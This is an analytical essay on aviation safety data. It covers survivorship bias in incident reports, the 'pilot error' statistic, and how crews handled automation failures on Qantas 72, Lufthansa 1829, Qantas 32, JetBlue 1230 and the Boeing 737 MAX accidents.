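accidents = *N* × (1 − *c*) × *a*

The archives supply the two totals on the left, but the four terms on the right are unknown. Reading more reports, or reading them more carefully, won't determine the unknowns. Somebody has to count the faults independently, including the ones nobody caught.

Mixing accidents with incidents doesn't solve the problem either. An ICAO panel studied automation using reports of 77 accidents and 309 major incidents. If every incident were a successful recovery and every accident a failed one, crews would have recovered in 80% of those cases. The same calculation for the 26 accidents and 20 major incidents in the PARC/CAST study gives 43%. The difference reflects which incidents boards chose to investigate and which reports the two groups chose to read, and surely not that one set of crews was twice as good as the other.

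Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the missing data with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, military planners wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The story fits the ASRS better than it fits the NASA team's point, which was that aviation studies its losses closely and ignores safe flights. Wald had data only on the aircraft that returned.

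### Records that don't depend on volunteers

Cockpit observers avoid much of this bias, because somebody else decides which flights they join and they record what they see whether or not the crew thinks it matters. But crews may be more careful with an observer behind them, and accidents are so rare that the samples are unlikely to include one. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners had about one accident for every 629,000 flights. At that rate, a sample of 9,155 flights has about a 1.5% chance of including an accident.

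Such a sample can establish little about how often malfunctions lead to accidents. As a rule of thumb, if an event never happens in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. So even if none of the roughly 1,800 observed flights with a malfunction ended in an accident, the true accident rate on such flights could be as high as 1 in 600, about a thousand times the average for all flights.

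NASA also surveyed samples of pilots about their recent flying, in a project called the National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service. A random sample of flights would have been ideal, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that this would have been neither economical nor feasible. Sampling pilots removes the bias of relying on volunteers, but like the ASRS, the survey misses faults that no pilot noticed.

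Flight recorders can capture corrections that nobody would report. Holbrook and colleagues studied 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. An algorithm identified conditions that tended to precede the excess speed. The researchers then searched the other 500 flights for cases where the same conditions appeared but the excess speed didn't follow. On one such flight the crew had reset the target speed, and on another they had slowed the descent. Both look like small, early corrections, although the recorder data don't show what the pilots intended. The study also can't show how often pilots make such corrections, because the sample was deliberately chosen so that half the flights were too fast.

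Data on every flight would still be hard to interpret. The NASA team cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights fully kept to the published route and heights. The other 87.6% presumably include mistakes, but some crews may have been avoiding storms, and the flight tracks don't show why a crew deviated.

Experimenters know how many faults occur in a simulator session because they introduce them. Butler describes recent work by Embry-Riddle and NASA that uses simulator sessions with heavy traffic, shifting winds and weather diversions. Pilots then watch a video of their session and explain what they were doing. Researchers code recordings of both the session and the explanation for signs that the crew anticipated trouble or planned for it. Such studies could eventually show how often pilots correct particular faults, but the rates would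 probably be higher than in ordinary flying because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

### The "pilot error" statistic

Human error is "implicated" in 70–80% of civil and military aviation accidents combined, according to a 2001 paper by Wiegmann and Shappell that Holbrook (2019) cites in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. People often use this figure to say that pilot error causes most accidents, which is a stronger claim. An accident can have several factors, and if a crew mishandles an aircraft after its automation fails, the accident adds to the human-error total even though the machine failed first.

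The figure has influenced ideas about removing pilots. When Uber was planning a network of flying taxis in 2016, it noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal accidents and argued for making the taxis fully autonomous as quickly as possible for safety.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 80% figure counts only accidents and leaves out the flights on which a pilot prevented one. Suppose a fleet has ten accidents, eight of them involving pilot error. Removing the pilots would prevent at most eight accidents but add all those that pilots currently prevent. Even assuming it prevented all eight, the same 80% figure is consistent with the total falling to 5, if pilots currently prevent 3 accidents, or rising to 32, if they prevent 30.

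Holbrook used a thought experiment to compare how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. The world's jets made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights without an accident, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

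This number has gained authority through repetition. Holbrook's 2019 slides call it a thought experiment, and a NASA team still called it a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the American pilots' union, ALPA. Two months later, *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) attributed it to "analysis of flight crew operational performance" and replaced human error with pilot error. *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, by the British pilots' union, BALPA, describes it as an estimate from a NASA study and uses it to argue against smaller crews. The underlying claim that pilots manage malfunctions on a fifth of flights also appears in Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*.

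The 157,000 figure is the number of flights with a malfunction divided by the number of accidents involving human error. It isn't a success rate, because most of those flights were probably in little danger and many of the accidents involved no malfunction. But it can be used as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have led to an accident without the pilots, then pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than human error contributed to. Nobody has measured the actual proportion, but this threshold seems low. If the proportion were one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, compared with 310 involving human error.

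BALPA argues that the true number of successful interventions is probably far higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions. This is a fair point, since pilots also deal with weather, traffic and other people's mistakes. But the calculation also leaves out nearly all of the pilots' own errors, because it counts successful interventions on every flight but human error only on the 310 flights that ended in accidents.

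The same method would make equipment look about 20 times better than pilots. Equipment worked without a malfunction on about 195 million of those flights. If malfunctions contributed to 15% of the 388 accidents, as in the small PARC/CAST sample, they contributed to about 58, or one for every 3.4 million trouble-free flights. This comparison is worthless, and the original is no fairer because it uses the same method.

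Cockpit observers have recorded some of the risks that pilots introduce. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft is not on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land when it should be. Airlines generally require crews to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) in that case, but PARC/CAST reported that only 3% did. Crews continued and landed within all limits on 87% of unstabilised approaches. On the other 10%, they landed safely but exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly long. Of the go-arounds, 98% also exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

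Observers recorded the approaches that crews continued as well as those they abandoned, so these percentages have a proper denominator. Crews usually left a problem uncorrected without harm. When they did correct it, they nearly always made a new error, though mostly a minor one.

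## Flights on which pilots contained a system's error

Accident investigators have reconstructed a few automation failures almost second by second. These reconstructions show how much time a crew had, what the pilots could see and what they could switch off, but the flights are too few and too unusual to supply the missing success rate. The four flights below all involved Airbus aircraft. On three, the computers lowered the nose without a pilot's command. On the other, an engine burst and the crew faced a very long series of automatic checklists.

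### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, in clear weather and with the autopilot on. The second officer had just relieved the first officer, who had left for a rest break. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders and crew interviews, and published its account in *In-flight upset* (2011).

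The aircraft had three identical units that measured its airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and motion. One began sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) and labelled the false airspeeds and angles of attack as valid.

| Time since the first false data (min:sec) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:02 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain flies by hand |
| 2:01 | The nose drops to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft loses 690 feet in 23 seconds |
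| 2:17 | The second officer tells everyone to sit down and fasten their seat belts |
| 4:42 | The nose drops again, to 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft loses 400 feet in 15 seconds |
| 4:45 | The flight controls switch to alternate law |
| about 52:00 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, in Western Australia |

In the first two minutes, the crew heard both stall and overspeed warnings, although nothing else suggested that the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those. Caution messages filled the ECAM, the Airbus display that lists faults and the steps for handling them. According to the ATSB, none of the messages required urgent action or indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain was still uneasy and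 told the second officer to call the first officer back. The second officer was on the phone to the cabin when the nose dropped.

One faulty unit was able to do this, even though the aircraft carried three, because of how the flight control computers processed angle of attack. The computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with nearly every kind of error, but the computers could accept a second spike if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as they returned to live data. They then reacted as if the wing were close to a stall and lowered the nose.

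The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. For about two seconds the aircraft did not respond, and it fell 150 feet. Then the controls worked normally and he climbed back to 37,000 feet. By then, people without seat belts had hit the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

In the time budget for escalation, *T* was about two seconds. The captain noticed the drop and pulled back almost immediately, but pulling had no effect until the two seconds were over, so no pilot could have corrected the drop in time.

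The crew could have stopped the spikes by shutting down the faulty unit in the two minutes before the first drop, but they had no good reason to do so at the time. The unit indicated a fault in its measurements of motion but not in its air data, and Airbus issued a procedure for this situation only after the accident. After the first drop, the crew carried out the steps shown on the ECAM, such as switching one of the flight control computers off and on again, but these steps did not remove the false angle of attack.

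The danger probably ended three seconds into the second drop, when the controls switched to alternate law. This removed the protection against a high angle of attack, so false readings presumably could no longer push the nose down. If so, the computers' own fallback logic had disabled the faulty function without the pilots knowing. They thought they were in direct law because the automatic trim had stopped working, and they expected another drop for the rest of the flight.

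The captain flew the rest of the flight by hand. The crew could not silence the continuing warnings. Messages scrolled across the ECAM faster than anyone could deal with them, and the crew concluded that the display was no longer useful. They called the airline's engineers in Sydney by satellite phone and, at their suggestion, switched off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference. The second officer controlled the cabin pressure manually. AIN (2017), an aviation news service, describes the captain gliding down deliberately fast with the engines at idle, worried that the nose would drop again. Its headline credits his military training.

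The ATSB commended the crew. According to passages from its report that pilots discussed in an online thread, *Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, the aircraft lost little height partly because the crew acted promptly. But the ATSB also considered it very unlikely that this design flaw could have caused anything worse. The crew therefore limited the harm, though probably not by much in the first drop. The seat-belt announcement, made nearly two and a half minutes before the second drop, may have done more good, although that drop was also gentler.

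The same fault has appeared on only three known flights in over 128 million hours of operation of that type of unit. One was in 2006, on the same aircraft and with the same unit, and the nose did not drop. That crew had no procedure for the fault either, so the aircraft more likely avoided the drop because no spikes happened to arrive 1.2 seconds apart than because of anything the crew did.

The investigation also shows why pilots' reports should be treated with caution. The captain told investigators that after the autopilot disconnected, he tried to engage each of the aircraft's two autopilots without success. Flight recorder data in ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009) show that the second autopilot engaged for 16 seconds until the crew disconnected it. If an experienced captain can misremember this within months of an accident, pilots who file ASRS reports must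 sometimes misremember events too.

### Lufthansa 1829

A Lufthansa A321 with 109 passengers took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. Eight minutes later, one of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2°, and a minute after that a second stuck at 4.6°, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

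A frozen sensor can be harder to spot than a dead one, because its reading stays plausible. An angle of attack of about 4° is normal in a climb, and for several minutes nothing went wrong. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower the maximum permitted angle as the Mach number rises. As the A321 climbed, its Mach number rose and the limit fell towards the two frozen readings, even though the aircraft's true angle was safe.

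At about 08:03, the captain noticed an early sign of this when a band on the airspeed scale began to grow. The band appears on each pilot's main display and marks the speeds at which the protection will take over. The protection activated near 31,000 feet. With the autopilot disengaged, the nose went down and the aircraft began to descend. The crew took about a minute to stop the descent, at roughly 27,000 feet, according to an interim report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

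According to the fuller accounts, the crew levelled the aircraft before disconnecting the air data units, but had to keep pulling back on the stick to hold it level because the protection was still commanding the nose down. The aircraft was stable, but holding it there was tiring and left the crew little in reserve if the protection commanded a stronger nose-down movement. An early press account, which a pilot quoted in the forum post *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*, claimed instead that even pulling the stick fully back could not correct the dive, and that the crew recovered only by disconnecting the units.

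AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* describes how the pilots exchanged text messages with the airline's maintenance engineers to get help. The engineers first suggested switching off air data unit 3. That had no effect, and the crew switched it back on. Twelve minutes later, the engineers wrote that the angle-of-attack values from units 1 and 2 appeared to be frozen and too high. They advised switching off both units if the problem persisted, warning that this would put the aircraft into alternate law, then added that switching off unit 2 might be enough. When the crew switched off unit 2, the aircraft immediately went into alternate law and they no longer had to pull back on the sidestick.

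The engineers' first suggestion was unit 3, which had the only one of the three sensors that still worked. They may have picked it because it disagreed with the other two. The flight control computers also discard a reading that disagrees with the other two. That is sensible if sensors fail independently, since two are then very unlikely to fail at once and in the same way, but not if one cause, such as ice, can block two of them within a minute.

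Turning off unit 2 solved the problem through the same logic. It left the computers with only one frozen sensor and one working sensor, and because their readings disagreed, the computers disabled the protection.

According to SKYbrary's summary of the BFU's interim report (2015), the crew switched off two units, but according to AeroInside they switched off only unit 2. AeroInside's account is probably right, because it follows the messages in order and switching off one unit would have been enough.

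Once the protection was no longer active, the crew used the remaining hour of the flight to check the aircraft's systems and prepare for the landing, which was uneventful. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* records no injuries and no damage. EASA later issued an emergency directive about blocked angle-of-attack sensors.

Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows pilots stopping a system's error from becoming an accident. The protection would have kept lowering the nose as long as the computers received the false angles, and the aircraft had already lost 4,000 feet in about a minute. At that rate it would have reached sea level in less than seven more minutes. This estimate is crude, since the rate would have changed with speed and other protections might have acted, but on this flight the crew levelled the aircraft by pulling the nose up.

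The case also supports the argument for soft limits, because the crew had to override the protection with a switch that was never meant for that purpose. Doing so removed a safeguard against stalling, but that safeguard was of very little use while it depended on two frozen sensors.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore for Sydney when one of its four engines broke apart. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large wiring bundles, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Qantas Airbus A380 uncontained engine failure* (Sullivan, 2010) reports that 440 passengers, 24 cabin crew and five pilots were on board.

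The difficulty on this flight was the amount of advice the pilots received, rather than a computer taking over the controls. The debris had damaged so many systems at once that the ECAM showed message after message about fuel, hydraulics, electrics, brakes and flight controls.

Engineers write most of these checklists for one fault at a time and assume that the rest of the aircraft is largely intact. On this flight the rest of the aircraft was also damaged, and the damage went beyond what designers were expected to anticipate from an engine failure, according to SKYbrary's *A388, en-route Batam Island Indonesia, 2010*. PARC/CAST was worried about a similar situation, in which a crew needs several checklists at once.

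The crew radioed an urgency call and kept the aircraft near Singapore while they worked through the messages. By their later accounts, this took most of an hour, and they decided against some of the steps. Their usual example is a fuel transfer. One wing was leaking and had become lighter than the other, and the standard remedy for an imbalance is to transfer fuel to the lighter wing. That remedy is reasonable when an aircraft has burned fuel unevenly, but not when a tank has a hole in it. The pilots left the fuel where it was because they reasoned that a transfer would send it from the sound wing into the damaged one.

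The crew followed most of the steps the ECAM displayed, so the flight is exaggerated when it is retold, as it often is, as a story of pilots overruling a computer. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that the crew landed safely "after completing the required actions for the multitude of system failures". The same investigation commended the pilots and cabin crew for working as a competent team and following standard procedures. Those procedures leave room for judgement, so a crew can decline a harmful step without breaking them. The pilots' achievement was to work through a very long list and identify the few items that didn't fit the situation.

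Before landing, the crew also tested how the aircraft handled, a way to check what still works without relying on the fault messages. They returned to Singapore and nobody on board was hurt, but falling debris slightly injured two people on the ground.

The crew had some advantages that make this case hard to generalise from. The ECAM's instructions were advisory, so the pilots could skip any step they doubted. The aircraft was still under control, which gave them time to argue about each step. By contrast, the pilots of US Airways 1549, who lost both engines shortly after take-off, had only a few minutes. There were also five pilots in the cockpit instead of the two that an A380 needs, so some could question the checklists while others flew.

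It is also unclear how much the crew's refusals to follow the checklists helped prevent harm, although bringing the badly damaged aircraft back certainly did. Pumping fuel into a leaking wing would have wasted some of it, but the aircraft was close to an airport and might have landed safely anyway.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 carrying 124 people from Cancún to Newark was flying at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account is from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). An early notice put the number of injured at ten.

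Published evidence suggests that the autopilot, rather than the pilots, corrected this flight's nose-down movement. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, relays preliminary information from the US authorities that the movement lasted about 4–5 seconds "before autopilot corrected". The airline's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) both state that the autopilot stayed on.

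The crew did not intervene in the drop by the definition used here, but they diverted, which got the injured to hospital sooner. The published accounts don't show whether the crew deliberately left the autopilot engaged or the drop ended before they could act.

The airline traced the fault to ELAC 2, one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), and replaced it. These computers take commands from the pilots or the autopilot and move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. According to the BEA's notice, the drop probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another.

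On 28 November, four weeks after the flight, Airbus (2025) said its analysis had found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The company's notice to airlines identified a weakness in one model of ELAC when it ran software version L104.

Airbus had in mind a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. The newsletter Visual Approach disputes that there was any solar flare to blame, arguing that the relevant measure is the protons reaching the Earth, not the X-rays from a flare. Even if it is right, a particle from another source could have corrupted the data, since cosmic rays and neutrons can also cause these upsets, as Daniels explains in a safety engineering publication. A corrupted ELAC might also have triggered the switchover that the BEA mentions,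 so the two explanations don't necessarily conflict.

The ATSB had earlier considered whether a particle strike set off the false data on Qantas 72. It found too little evidence to decide, but named particle strikes as an ongoing risk for aircraft equipment. The two flights had different computers and different faults, so the similarity does not show that they had the same cause.

The regulators acted on the same day as Airbus. EASA's emergency directive required airlines to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, though it allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. In most cases this meant replacing software L104 with L103+. The FAA issued a matching directive. The regulators were concerned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, could overload the aircraft's structure.

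About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected worldwide, and fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December, according to Airbus. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the work would take three hours of labour on each of about 550 aircraft in the United States.

Replacing the software made more sense than relying on pilots. A pilot watching the instruments at cruise altitude can't be expected to recognise and correct an unexplained drop in 4–5 seconds, and the structure might be overloaded sooner than that. Airbus could fix its fleet in a few days because it had a software version without the known weakness ready to install.

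The NTSB has published facts but no finding of probable cause, and it says the investigation is ongoing. EASA replaced its emergency directive in July 2026, mainly to clarify which computers were affected and which could replace them, but it still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they allege the airline already knew of problems with the ELACs. No investigator has confirmed this allegation.

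### What the crews could and could not do

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | Qantas 32 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 2 seconds once the nose dropped | About a minute to stop the descent, then much longer to find the cause | The better part of an hour for the checklists | 4–5 seconds |
| Could the crew remove the system's authority? | Not in time | Yes, by switching off an air data unit | Yes, by leaving a step undone | Not in time |
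| Did a procedure exist? | Not for this fault | Apparently not; engineers worked one out during the flight | For single faults, but not for the combination | None that could have worked in seconds |
| What did experience contribute? | Choosing the reliable instruments and landing by hand | Holding the nose up and judging the engineers' advice | Recognising steps that didn't fit the damage | Nothing visible in ending the drop |
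| Effect of the crew's actions | Limited the harm | Prevented harm | Prevented harm on board | The autopilot ended the drop |

The height an aircraft loses is a poor guide to how many people are injured. Lufthansa 1829 lost 4,000 feet and nobody was hurt, while JetBlue 1230 lost 100 feet and 22 people were injured. Injuries in the cabin depend mostly on how abruptly the aircraft moves and who is wearing a seat belt. Height matters more for whether the aircraft survives. A crew can therefore prevent a crash without being able to prevent injuries, and counting only one of these gives a misleading picture of what the crew achieved.

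Time seems to explain most of why the Lufthansa crew prevented harm while the Qantas 72 crew could only limit it. The Lufthansa crew faced a steady push that they could counter while somebody worked out the cause. On Qantas 72, the captain reacted immediately, but most of the harm came before the controls responded, so the Lufthansa pilots were not obviously better. Being able to turn a system off helps only if the crew has time to find the right switch, which on the Lufthansa flight took more than 12 minutes and help from engineers on the ground, even though the crew knew something was wrong.

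It is harder to tell how much experience mattered. The Qantas 72 captain had 13,592 flying hours, and his judgement about which instruments to believe probably helped. But within 16 seconds of the first drop, the second officer, who had 2,070 hours in total and only 480 on the A330, had switched on the seat-belt sign and told the passengers to strap in. No one has tested a less experienced crew on exactly the same failure. The closest comparison in the accident record is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which different crews, beginning with that of Lion Air 043, faced the same kind of fault.

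## The Boeing 737 MAX: three flights with the same kind of fault

On 28 October 2018, a false angle-of-attack reading caused a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to lower its nose automatically and repeatedly, but the crew of flight 043 landed it safely in Jakarta. The next morning, the same aircraft, operating as flight 610, had the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Few accident records allow such a close comparison of how different crews responded to the same design flaw.

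### What MCAS did

The software that lowered the nose was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which ran in the flight control computers. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so the nose rises more readily at high angles of attack. According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in that situation.

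MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser (the tailplane) by 0.27° a second for up to nine or ten seconds to push the nose down. On flight 302, the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The scale runs from 0, fully nose down, to 17, and the take-off setting that day was 5.6. Two full activations with little correction between them would therefore take the stabiliser from its take-off setting nearly to the nose-down end.

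The pilots could stop MCAS in several ways:

- **Trim switches.** Switches on each control wheel interrupted MCAS and moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.
- **Flaps.** MCAS did not work with the flaps extended.
- **Autopilot.** MCAS did not work with the autopilot on, but the autopilot won't engage if a pilot is pulling on the column with a force of more than 5 pounds.
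- **Cut-out switches.** These removed power from the electric trim motor, and the pilots then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

Pulling back on the column, as most pilots would do first, raised the nose but did not stop MCAS. On the four steps of authority, MCAS was a system that acted unless vetoed, and the pilots' trim switches vetoed it for only five seconds. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than those switches could. In one exchange on flight 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back 1.6 units.

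Before the first accident, neither the flight manual nor pilot training mentioned MCAS. Pilots did have a checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", and its remedy, using the cut-out switches, was also the right one if MCAS malfunctioned.

Many aircraft also lacked an alert that should have been standard. The message "AOA DISAGREE" was meant to appear when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds. By mistake, the display software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Neither the Lion Air nor the Ethiopian aircraft showed the alert. It might not have helped the pilots much, because its checklist at the time gave them no action to take.

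### Lion Air 043

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing speed and altitude faults since 26 October. Mechanics in Bali replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October but didn't notice that the replacement read 21° too high. Investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested it properly, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

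On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker (the stall warning that shakes the control column) started just after take-off. The captain handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly. MCAS then lowered the nose three times, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain used the cut-out switches to cut power to the trim motor. When he later restored power, the nose-down trim came back almost immediately, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

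An off-duty third pilot was travelling in the cockpit jump seat, and according to PBS he helped the crew override the system. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, confirmed his presence nearly five months later, as Swaragita (2019) reported in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight*. The headline credits him with saving the flight, which may be too generous, because the captain had asked for his help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Either way, the crew had an extra person, qualified on the MAX, who did not have to fly or talk to controllers.

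The crew continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for almost all of the roughly 90-minute flight, a decision the KNKT called "highly unusual". After landing, the crew reported some of the malfunctions but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cut-out switches. They could not report "AOA DISAGREE" because the aircraft never displayed it, yet only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the fault. The missing alert probably hindered maintenance more than it hindered the crew in flight.

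### Lion Air 610

Two different pilots took over in the morning. Before departure, the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the faults in the aircraft's log. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps came fully up about two minutes later, MCAS activated for the first time on that flight.

Eight seconds after that, the captain ordered the flaps out again, and three seconds later he used his trim switches. The crew soon had the flaps at position 5, which disabled MCAS, though they seem not to have realised this. After nearly two minutes they began to retract the flaps, again without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed as soon as the flaps were up.

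Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile the first officer was working on the wrong problem, because the captain had told him to carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. He took more than a minute to find the checklist, then read it aloud while answering a controller who kept giving the aircraft new headings. The captain also called an engineer who was travelling as a passenger, and soon asked somebody to "look what happened". Flight 610 may therefore also have had a third person in the cockpit, though not a MAX pilot.

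The captain then asked the first officer to fly. The first officer also trimmed against MCAS, but in shorter bursts, for about 10 seconds in total compared with 24 seconds of nose-down trim. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the recording ended 66 seconds after the handover. Neither pilot had used the cut-out switches.

### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned in an emergency directive that one falsely high angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim commands, and it referred pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual in November 2018, four months before its own crash.

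On flight 302, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5° just after take-off, while the right sensor showed about 15°. The stick shaker started. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third try it stayed on for about half a minute, then disconnected. MCAS activated four seconds later.

| Time since MCAS first activated (min:sec) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:09 | MCAS moves the stabiliser to 2.1 units; the captain pulls with a force of about 90 pounds |
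| 0:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again |
| 0:28 | The captain trims up for nine seconds, interrupting MCAS |
| 0:35 | The first officer twice suggests the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees |
| about 0:38 | The crew switch off the trim motor, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 0:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move |
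| 1:54 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working |
| about 3:11 | The crew have restored the trim motor; they try the autopilot and trim up briefly |
| 3:21 | MCAS activates for five seconds and moves the stabiliser to 1 unit |
| 3:44 | The recording ends |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser trimmed well towards nose down. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did.

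Air loads on the tail, which grow with speed, probably made the hand wheel impossible to turn. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the switches, and it soon passed its 340-knot limit. The engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight, partly because of the same false reading. It had corrupted the captain's airspeed, which then disagreed with the other airspeed, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The crew got no explicit alert about this. Both pilots called out the speed, but neither reduced the thrust.

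### The three flights compared

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Left sensor read 21° too high | Same sensor, same error | Left sensor read up to 59° more than the right |
| Main alerts | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreement | The same, then low airspeed and terrain | Stick shaker, anti-ice caution, "don't sink", overspeed |
| Information about the fault | None | None | A directive giving the symptom and the procedure |
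| People in the cockpit | Three pilots | Two pilots, later perhaps an engineer | Two pilots |
| Cut-out switches | Used, released, used again | Not used | Used after 38 seconds, released about two and a half minutes later |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

### Did hiding MCAS cause the deaths?

A common account of the accidents is that Boeing hid a function from pilots and that the secrecy killed people. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

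1. MCAS pushed the nose down because of false data.
2. The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.
3. Because they didn't know, they failed to see that the cut-out switches would stop it.
4. If they had known, they would have used the switches in time and survived.

No investigator disputes the first premise. The second is true of both Lion Air crews.

The best evidence for the third is what the crew of flight 610 did with the flaps. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so the crew accidentally disabled it by extending them and then reactivated it by retracting them. If they had known how MCAS worked, they would have had a strong reason to leave the flaps down.

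Flight 043 counts against the third premise, because its crew had never heard of MCAS and used the switches anyway. A pilot can see that the trim is moving by itself and stop it without knowing which software is responsible. But this crew had help, and one success from two uninformed crews doesn't show that not knowing about MCAS was harmless.

Flight 302 is the main difficulty for the fourth premise. The information seems to have helped the crew diagnose the fault faster. The first officer had only 361 flying hours and suggested the switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, whereas the first officer on flight 610 had more than 5,000 hours and never suggested them. The Ethiopian crew still died, because knowing which switches to use wasn't enough once the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast.

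One reply is that the Ethiopian pilots still knew too little, because awareness includes knowing whether a function's inputs are sound. Nothing in the cockpit clearly showed them that the left angle-of-attack sensor was wrong. The captain said "left alpha vane", another name for that sensor, about four minutes after it failed and 50 seconds before the recording ended. Even then, he was reading a warning about the sensor's heater. This reply is plausible, but it shifts the argument from secrecy to cockpit displays.

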